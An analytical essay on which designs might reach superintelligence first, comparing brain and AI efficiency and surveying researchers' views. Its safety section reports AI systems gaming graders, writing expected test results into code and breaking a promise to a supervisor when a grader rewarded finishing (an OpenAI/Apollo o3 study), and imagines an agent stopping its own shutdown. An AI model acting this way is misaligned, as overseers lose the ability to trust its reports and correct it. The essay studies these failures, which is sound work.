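People learn to talk, reason and drive from far less data than AI systems need, and the brain does it on about 20 watts. Some researchers conclude that the brain has a learning method that AI developers have yet to find. The gap in data supports them, because neither bigger networks nor the wide range of subjects a model learns fully explains it. But superintelligence may not require such a method, since developers can use far more computing power and electricity than any brain does.

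### Data, energy and computation compared

Young American children hear about 12,000 words a day from adults, according to all-day recordings that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017. At that rate, a person would hear about 80 million words by age 18. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 language model Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 27 trillion words.

A brain uses around 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. The largest AI data centre by power, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can use that much in 18 seconds. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But a data centre can train several models or serve many users at once, so the 18-second figure doesn't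 compare one mind with another.

Computation is the hardest of the three to compare, because nobody knows how much the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match its abilities, given the right software. At that rate, thirty years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, would take about 10^24 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Newer models may well have used more, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year.

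| | Person | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 80 million by age 18 | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | 340,000 |
| Power | 20 watts | 1,037 megawatts (New Carlisle) | 52 million |
| Operations used in learning | 10^24 in 30 years | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 500 |

The last ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Carlsmith's preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. On that estimate, Grok 4's training used as much computation as a brain does in 5 to 50,000 lifetimes. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second, in which case a single lifetime would involve far more computation than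 any training run. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus.

### How much of the data gap is real

Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying around 10 bytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, several times the size of Qwen3's training text. However, most of this data is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind learn to speak and reason too, so sight can't explain most of the gap.

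A better reply is that a language model learns far more subjects than any child. Qwen3 handles 119 languages as well as law, medicine and programming. Someone who read eight hours a day for 50 years would get through about 2 billion words, and would need some 12,000 such lifetimes to finish Qwen3's training text.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran in 2023, made the comparison fairer by limiting models to 100 million words. The winning design beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and basic understanding, though it trained on the same text many times. This shows that developers with plenty of data waste a lot of it. But the winner couldn't do most of what an 18-year-old can.

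Bigger networks alone probably wouldn't close the gap either. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to language models that predicts how loss depends on network size and data. Under this formula, a network with unlimited weights trained on a child's 80 million words would have a loss of about 4.0, compared with 1.94 for their 70-billion-weight model. The unlimited network would typically give the right next token a probability of about 2%, compared with 14% for the 70-billion-weight model. This is a rough extrapolation, because the formula describes models trained on a single pass through much larger datasets, but it suggests that current training uses data poorly.

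This waste matters because the supply of text is limited. Epoch AI estimates that the datasets used to train language models grow 3.7-fold a year, while the largest public collections are only about ten times the size of the largest models' training sets. At that pace, developers would use up these collections in less than two years, and much of the text is too low in quality to be useful.

People also need less practice than AI to learn physical skills. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. But a teenager already knows what a pedestrian is and roughly what one will do next, so the 50 hours mainly measure how well people reuse what they know.

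### Byrnes's case for a compact new method

Steven Byrnes, whose work is also discussed under neuromorphic AI, argued in 2025 that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His main evidence is that the brain's learning method has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes and must also specify the rest of the body. Human brains have changed little in design since people began farming, yet people have since invented computers and rockets.

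This shows that a short learning method can produce general intelligence. It doesn't show that language models use the wrong one, because the program that trains a transformer is also short. Byrnes also needs to show that language models have a limit that people don't. He thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes existing knowledge a natural limit. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are strong evidence against this. Byrnes had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a great deal of effort, and a language model has since proved it with a mathematician's guidance. His other test, which no language model has passed, is to found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that none ever will.

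Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that training would take about a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is 2 × 10^13 operations a second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this training in about three weeks. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the ten chips would take about three years and a thousand chips would take 11 days.

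A comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objects that the speed of reading memory would be a tighter limit than the speed of arithmetic. Running a network with as many connections as the brain would require reading about 10^14 bytes a second. A top gaming GPU can read only 10^12, so the network would need about 100 of them. Byrnes doubts that the brain stores that much information. Even if the objection is right, thousands of companies and universities could afford 100 gaming GPUs.

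In his boldest estimate, Byrnes says the new method may go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with only 0 to 30 person-years of research, in at most about two calendar years. He compares it with AlphaZero, which started from nothing and passed the best humans without stopping at their level. A system that learns this way has to work out everything for itself, so Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would probably stop it from becoming useful at all.

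Chess also provides a slower precedent, since programs took 30 years to get from beating Hubert Dreyfus, an amateur, to beating Garry Kasparov. Byrnes could fairly answer that those programs used a worse method than AlphaZero. But AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, which a system learning to run a company or a laboratory would lack. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess about a method nobody has found, and there is no good way to test it yet.

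### Evolution and gradual arrival

One reply to Byrnes is that evolution did much of the brain's training before birth. Newborns only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that people may be better only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world", not at learning in general. If so, a brain-like method might have no special advantage at predicting how a protein folds.

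Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge in a 750-megabyte genome, but it could have passed on a good learning rule, useful drives and a sensible order in which to learn things. Byrnes thinks AI lacks exactly these things, so the reply explains the brain's greater efficiency without showing that he is wrong. It does suggest that the missing pieces could be hard to find. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations, some 200 trillion times as many as Grok 4's training. Engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, but nobody knows how much more efficient their search would need to be.

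Other critics accept that a better method exists but expect it to arrive gradually, because an incomplete version would be useful and developers would combine it with their existing models long before it could do everything by itself. Reasoning models, which added large-scale reinforcement learning to pretrained models, are a good precedent. Since they appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

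Byrnes thinks a brain-like method would behave differently, because early versions would look useless next to language models and attract little money or attention. He also argues that progress would be slow only if there were a bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be. Possible bottlenecks include the time real-world experiments take. Whether the new method can build on pretrained models seems to matter most. Companies would have good reason to use it early if it can, while a sudden jump is more plausible if it has to start from random connections.

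### Cannell's argument from physical limits

Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for GPU time, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing in 2022 and 2023 that the brain is already close to the physical limits on computation and that deep learning already uses much of the brain's method. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI slightly more intelligent than people quickly makes itself vastly more efficient. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than physics requires. If the true figure is closer to ten times, there is much less room for such a gain in efficiency.

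The basic limit comes from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts would pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Cannell argues that real costs are much higher. A reliable bit needs about 50 times the minimum energy, signals lose energy along the brain's wiring, and each connection performs something like an analogue multiplication, for which he estimates about 6,000 electronvolts at 8-bit precision.

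*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the laws of physics don't require this extra energy use. By its calculation, a digital computer could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase. His claim is therefore about engineering, and future inventions could overturn it.

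Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, although some other processes in cells are very efficient. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives a similar opinion, with the example that nerves telling a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires.

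Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, a superintelligence could use more power. He estimated that, if we understood the rest of how the brain works, about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on a kilowatt each. At that rate, the New Carlisle data centre could power about a million agents. We can also infer little from energy per operation about what a better algorithm could achieve, since the brains of great scientists use about as much power as anyone else's. Cannell's argument is stronger against a sudden takeoff, because an AI that needs more hardware has to wait for someone to build it, and Epoch AI reports that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

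### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks the problem with current models is what they learn to predict. A language model learns to predict the exact next token, which works for text. But a video contains many details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them.

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. One network, the encoder E, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor P, forecasts the summary of what comes next. For a robot, training reduces the error

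|P(E(x), a) − E(y)|

where x is what the camera shows now, a is the robot's action and y is what the camera shows afterwards. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of a cup. It could also cheat by giving everything the same summary, which would make every forecast perfect and useless. Meta's version discourages this by taking the target, E(y), from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

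The robot plans from a picture of the goal. It predicts the outcomes of many sequences of actions, chooses the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to the goal's, carries out the first action and then plans again.

Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Their model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were new to it, and picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. These are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple and people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. The model also learned from more experience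 than a child gets, since a million hours of video is about 170 years of waking life.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which aims to build world models that can predict the effects of actions in general. In theory, these could cover abstract goals, such as entering a new market, as well as physical ones. Transformer reports that the company raised over $1 billion with no plans to generate revenue, and that planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

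The limitations of models that predict pixels show why LeCun wants an alternative. Google's Genie 3 generates photorealistic worlds from text, but an agent can explore one for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. Models may need a lot of data to understand the physical world better, whether or not they predict pixels. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", roughly where language models were in 2019. The most useful data for improving them is first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

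## Which designs would be easier to make safe?

Someone who found a brain-like learning method might build a powerful AI without understanding what it had learned. In 2014, Nick Bostrom preferred mathematical designs for this reason. Language models partly confirm this worry, since nobody fully understands them and training by reward has given them habits their developers did not want. But these models also learn from human text, which probably makes them safer than agents that learn only from reward. Proofs and readable rules make some properties of a system easier to check, but they don't ensure that its builders gave it the right goal.

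### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom judged the routes largely by how much their builders would have to understand. People who work out a design from first principles need to know why it works, but engineers can succeed without that knowledge by copying features of the brain or using massive hardware. Bostrom therefore considered the mathematical route more desirable than neuromorphic AI or brute force. He thought the most attractive route was to enhance people first, so that a more competent generation would oversee the transition to superintelligence.

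Understanding a design is not enough to make it safe. AIXI can be written as a single formula, yet Bostrom wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, it would destroy the world if someone could run it. The formula specifies exactly what AIXI maximises, but nothing in it connects the reward signal to what people want.

Language models were developed by something close to brute force, and some of their behaviour fits his worry. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that try to score well by writing the expected test results into their code, training on the test set or playing down problems.

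Researchers may still come to understand these models after building them. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire examined the open model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function. Only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to a summary by Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*. If this holds up, networks are easier to study than most researchers assumed. But researchers would need to know much more than what each neuron does to predict how the whole network will behave.

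### The boat that would not finish the race

In early research at OpenAI, agents learned to play a boat-racing game, which became a well-known example of a badly chosen reward. OpenAI wanted the boats to finish the race but rewarded them for points, earned by hitting targets along the course. As Transformer describes, the agents drove in circles collecting points instead. Suppose a course has 20 targets, and a boat can circle past three that keep reappearing. After seven loops it has hit 21 targets, more than a boat that completes the course. The learning method worked, but the reward did not express the goal, a problem researchers call reward misspecification.

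Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including chances for a model to tamper with its reward or grade its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

The potential harm grows with the agent's power. A reader commenting on the essay *Physics of RL* describes an agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, the kind of measured reward that Silver and Sutton propose. A very capable agent could maximise this reward by forcing the user to exercise and stopping anyone who tried to switch the agent off.

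### Models that try to please the grader

The boat earned points in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn reward and does it. A reward-seeking model might notice a way to cheat on a coding task but solve the task honestly because it expects the grader to catch cheating. The danger is that it would cheat if it expected nobody to check.

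Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. The team trained the models on documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

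The measure is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style:

Grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the grader prefers its opposite)

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the users would have a gap of −100 points. Across 14 coding tests, o3 tended to side more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

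Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool. In the documents, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
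| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The gaps between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

This is strong evidence about one training run, but the effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in many ways, so it is unclear which difference matters.

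Reward-seeking may be hard to remove once it arises. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants behaves like an honest one, so training rewards both equally. OpenAI reports that a small amount of training on good traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction, and improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it recognised them.

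### Why varied training might spread reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for the spread of a single trait:

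dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the trait, and L is its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). The advantage g measures how much better those answers score, and κη is a constant for the training method. The product π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show the trait and 0.25 when half do. By this measure, a trait found in 1% of answers therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them with the same advantage.

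Training on a variety of tasks can help a rare trait get past this slow start. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants could get practice in all of it. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

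That model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither assumption is certain, and useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that motives of this kind will arise. But if varied training does spread reward-seeking, that is a problem for pure reinforcement learning as well as for language models, because Silver's plan would also need a very wide range of environments.

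### Values learned from human text

Adam Marblestone argues that language models are probably easier to make safe than systems that learn only from experience. Predicting human text gives a model an approximation of human values, which Marblestone told the publication Transformer is "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". For example, a model trained on text about boat races has learned that people want to finish them. An agent trained only on points learns its goal from the reward alone, so a mistake in the reward matters more. Marblestone thinks developers may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on human text first, and that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

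The main weakness of this argument is that reward training can change what pretraining provides. The o3 versions that broke their promises had also learned from human text. Pretraining may even make reward-seeking easier, because a model can learn what a grader is from text about AI training. Learning what humans value is different from acting on it, since a model must also learn about liars to predict what they write. Marblestone's argument still seems right as a comparison with an agent that starts from nothing, but pretraining's advantage may shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning.

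Steven Byrnes made a related argument about brain-like AI in 2025. He argued that people care about one another partly because of innate social drives, which are separate from the brain's general learning method, so an engineer could copy the method without the drives. The resulting AI might understand people very well but use that knowledge only to get what it was rewarded for. Byrnes thinks language models partly avoid this because, for them, predicting what a decent person would write is nearly the same as writing it.

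Builders could try to give a brain-like AI social drives too. Byrnes hopes for this, but nobody yet knows enough about how the brain produces these drives to copy them. Another objection is that a system trained by reward need not come to want reward itself. People can refuse to try a drug because they know it would feel extremely good. This shows that a bad outcome is not inevitable, but builders would still need a method for choosing what the AI will want instead.

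### What a proof would secure

Proof-based seed AI addresses a different danger, that a system's goals might change as it rewrites itself. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function. If its axioms are true, a rewrite it has proved beneficial will serve that function at least as well as the old program would have. But the function may not capture what the machine's builders intended.

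Requiring a machine to prove that a rewrite of its code is better would preserve a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the builders of a racing machine define utility as points. One rewrite would make it finish the race with 100 points, and another would make it drive in circles and earn 120. The machine could prove that circling is better, and Schmidhuber's optimality theorem would still hold. If the builders then proposed a rewrite that valued finishing instead, the machine could not prove that it was better, because finishing would earn 20 fewer points.

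A further problem is that a machine that maximises a reward signal would have a reason to take control of whatever sends the signal. Its builders could instead define a goal about the outside world, but they would then have to express terms such as "healthy" or "free" in formal logic.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that stated goals also tend to mix ends with means. For example, a hospital might reward a system for sending patients home, because patients usually go home when they are well. A system that treated sending patients home as an end would discharge people who were still sick, and a proof-based system would pass the same error to its successors. Until someone can write a goal good enough to keep permanently, it seems safer to use proof for narrower guarantees and let people correct the goal.

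### Safety when tests decide

Systems that accept changes based on tests can become unsafe without failing any test at the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using language models that repeatedly rewrote programs to make them more efficient. The programs had to check a user's permission before each protected action. Some rewrites saved work by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token had a new version number, and these rewrites passed all the tests.

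After four rounds, the team changed the service so that a user's permission could depend on someone else's, which could end without changing the version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, while the original programs, which checked every time, remained correct.

The team also ran 48 longer searches with components from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the searches relied on old test scores, 22 of them kept choosing an unsafe program, even though each had a correct one in its archive. Repeating the tests under the new rules made all 48 choices correct on the main tests, but after 60 rounds, separate tests still found three unsafe programs.

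Keeping the current program whenever every proposed replacement failed also caused a failure. In 14 cases the current program was unsafe too, and this rule left it running each time. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14. In the main experiment, full testing under current rules led to fully correct programs that still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests.

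A proof would not have prevented the failure that followed the rule change. To prove that storing the answer was safe, a system would have had to assume that any loss of permission changes the version number. That assumption was true when the system adopted the rewrite but later became false. Proofs about a changing world therefore also need regular checks. The experiment had exact rules about which actions were allowed, but developers have no comparable test for whether a system's goals are still the ones people want.

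### Whether readable rules stay readable

Symbolic AI has a safety advantage because people can read its rules. Readable rules did not prevent an early case of reward hacking in Lenat's program EURISKO, but they let him see what the responsible heuristic was doing.

Reading the rules gets much harder as their number grows. Cyc has tens of millions of assertions, and at ten seconds each, a person would need about 14 working years to read 10 million of them. Reading them separately would also not show how they combine. Even MYCIN's roughly 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs. Cyc can print the steps behind an answer so that people can check it, but nobody could read all the answers it might give.

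Explicit reasoning can also be too long or unfamiliar to understand. Mathematicians can inspect every step of the 17-million-line Riemann proof, but they are still working out how to explain it. A symbolic superintelligence would probably write most of its own rules, perhaps using concepts that no person had used before. A computer could still search those rules for a forbidden action, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights. But people would have to define that action in terms that matched the system's concepts.

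## Which design is likely to get there first?

The first superintelligence will most likely be developed from language models trained further by reinforcement learning, though these may need one or two undiscovered ideas. Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling current methods would produce even human-level AI. But developers could add a missing idea to language models, while a rival design would have to catch up with systems that already prove major theorems and help develop their successors.

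### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and each could choose several of 17 options. The table compares some of the results, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with how today's leading models work.

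| Approach | Share who chose it | Role in today's leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Small |
| Integrated cognitive architectures, such as Soar | 42.0% | Small |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Small |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| A completely unknown method | 32.5% | Arguably the transformer |
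| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Tools and proof checkers |
| Algorithmic complexity theory, the field behind AIXI | 20.7% | Little direct role |
| No method will ever work | 17.8% | – |

The three main ingredients of language models ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, and reinforcement learning was not on the list. The first survey invitations went out in November 2012, weeks after a neural network called AlexNet had won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. The one-third of respondents who chose an unknown method were arguably right, since the transformer appeared about five years later.

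The question was about human-level AI, and today's models still fall short of that in some respects. The ranking would look better if the missing ideas came from neuroscience or cognitive science, which the respondents favoured.

The answers also depended on who replied. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run, and only 29 came from the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Whole brain emulation got 46% among people at a conference on general AI and 0% among the most-cited researchers. Which method people preferred made no clear difference to when they expected human-level AI.

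### Newer surveys on scaling and symbolic methods

The best-known recent survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), received 475 responses, 67% from people in universities and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. According to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

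This is a clear majority against scaling alone, but it does not show that respondents favour another design. Someone who thinks language models only need a better memory would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who wants to start over with a design based on the brain. The survey also came before most of the achievements of 2026, and reasoning models were only a few months old when it closed.

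AAAI asked more directly about symbolic AI. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, and 24.8% thought it would require at least 75%. However, only about 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% is roughly 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. Most of those who answered worked on related topics.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. A language model that writes a proof and submits it to Lean might count as mostly neural by computing power but half symbolic by number of components. The same respondents defined reasoning loosely, and only 23.7% thought it had to involve a formal system and solver. Their answers support combining the two approaches more than returning to hand-written rules, and 76.9% rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important.

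No newer survey seems to have repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about methods. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in 2024, but asked about risks and benefits instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers when AGI might arrive and what could enable or block it.

Surveys about dates give another reason to treat expert opinion with caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys only a year apart. It also finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If opinions about dates can change that fast, the 2025 answers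 about scaling may already be outdated.

### Google DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues start where these surveys stop, with an existing AGI, and describe four routes from there to superintelligence: further scaling, a new paradigm, groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Developers could follow all four at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

The scaling route continues with today's language models. Each year, computing hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much performance for the same price, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computation as the year before for the same result. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase. But they warn that extra computation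 does little to help a search unless there are good ways to narrow it.

Two of the four designs fall under the new-paradigm route. Genewein and colleagues mention pretraining by reinforcement learning, which is close to what Silver wants, and a shift to spiking neurons and neuromorphic hardware. They think such changes might make AI much more efficient with data or energy but are nearly impossible to forecast.

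They distinguish these shifts from "evolutions" of the present method, such as continual learning and a much longer memory. They say researchers broadly agree that the present method needs some additions to reach AGI, and that many are already working on them. The method is also moving towards reinforcement learning without such a shift. Over the past year, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more computing power than pretraining.

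The third route, through groups of agents, does not depend on any of the four designs. Genewein and colleagues argue that if developers could run millions or billions of human-level systems, each much faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that together they were a superintelligence. This favours whichever design reaches human level first, because its owners could copy it immediately. However, identical copies may have identical blind spots. In Epoch AI's workplace test, models preferred their own output to better human work, and copies of the same model would probably share that bias.

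Seed AI belongs to the fourth route, recursive improvement, but the requirement for proof does not fit it well. Genewein and colleagues note that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself. Their version of recursive improvement is much broader:

- AI can write better code and design better models and chips.
- It can produce proofs, tools and other data from which the next model learns.
- Groups of agents can specialise, and use the resources they save to grow.

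A Gödel machine is mainly a strict form of the first. They see evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers for all three, because developers need fast and reliable ways to measure general intelligence above the human level. Proof could help with this in critical parts of a system, which an agent could repair with verified code.

Symbolic AI appears in the paper as a source of tools, such as code interpreters, that a model can use for work that needs more than human precision. The paper does not present it as a separate route to superintelligence.

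The theory of AIXI gives the language-model route some support. Pretraining a large network on varied data approximates AIXI's method of prediction, and reinforcement learning or search can provide something like its planning. Genewein and colleagues therefore see no known theoretical barrier between the present paradigm and superintelligence, though they call the argument incomplete. The argument shows that the approach has the right general form, but not how much data or computation it would need.

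If superintelligence is developed from AGI, more than one design could be responsible for getting there first. For example, a human-level language model could help invent the brain-like or experience-based system that finally becomes superintelligent. The time between the two stages is uncertain. In the 2012–13 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would far surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%.

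### Are one or two big ideas missing?

Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that current methods are missing something big, which makes him more optimistic about them than most of the AAAI respondents seem to be. He has unusually good information because he runs one of the laboratories that would find out first, but he also has a commercial interest in the success of those methods.

Ilya Sutskever is more pessimistic about scale and claims that an age of research has returned, but this does not favour an older design either. He expects researchers to use the very large computers built during the age of scaling, so the new ideas would still be about training neural networks. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has less computing power than the largest laboratories, so it would benefit if ideas mattered more.

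The Riemann proof appeared about a year after Sutskever says the age of scaling ended. It shows that progress has not stalled, but either larger training runs or new methods could explain it, and Sutskever would count new methods as research.

### How long a new idea might take

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if a big idea is missing, it could arrive soon. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted t years, a typical guess is that it will last about t more. He applies it to the gap between two great advances.

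The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in that gap. The share of the gap that has already passed, f, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If t years have passed, the whole gap is t/f years long. The remaining wait is longer than x years only if f is below t/(t + x), so

P(wait longer than x years) = t/(t + x)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so t is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three more years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. The chance of one within nine years is 50%. Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm have no good reason to think it is far off.

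The answer depends heavily on which past advance the missing idea has to match. This table applies the formula to the milestones on Alexander's list.

| The next advance must match | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
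| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The rule also assumes that we are at a random moment between advances, which is doubtful and can mislead, as past cases show. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given an 89% chance of an equally large advance by 2026. By Alexander's count, none came. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a 25% chance of the next great advance by 1979, but that advance didn't come until 2010. In any gap, the 25% forecast comes true only for people who ask during the last quarter of the gap. The rule's odds are right on average over the whole gap, but nobody knows which part of it they are in.

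Another estimate comes from assuming that advances arrive at a steady average rate. There have been two in the 59 years since 1967, deep learning and the transformer, which implies about a 10% chance of another within three years. If we count only from 2010, there has been one in 16 years, which implies about 17%. Both figures are lower than Alexander's, though even the lower rate implies a roughly 50% chance of another advance within 20 years.

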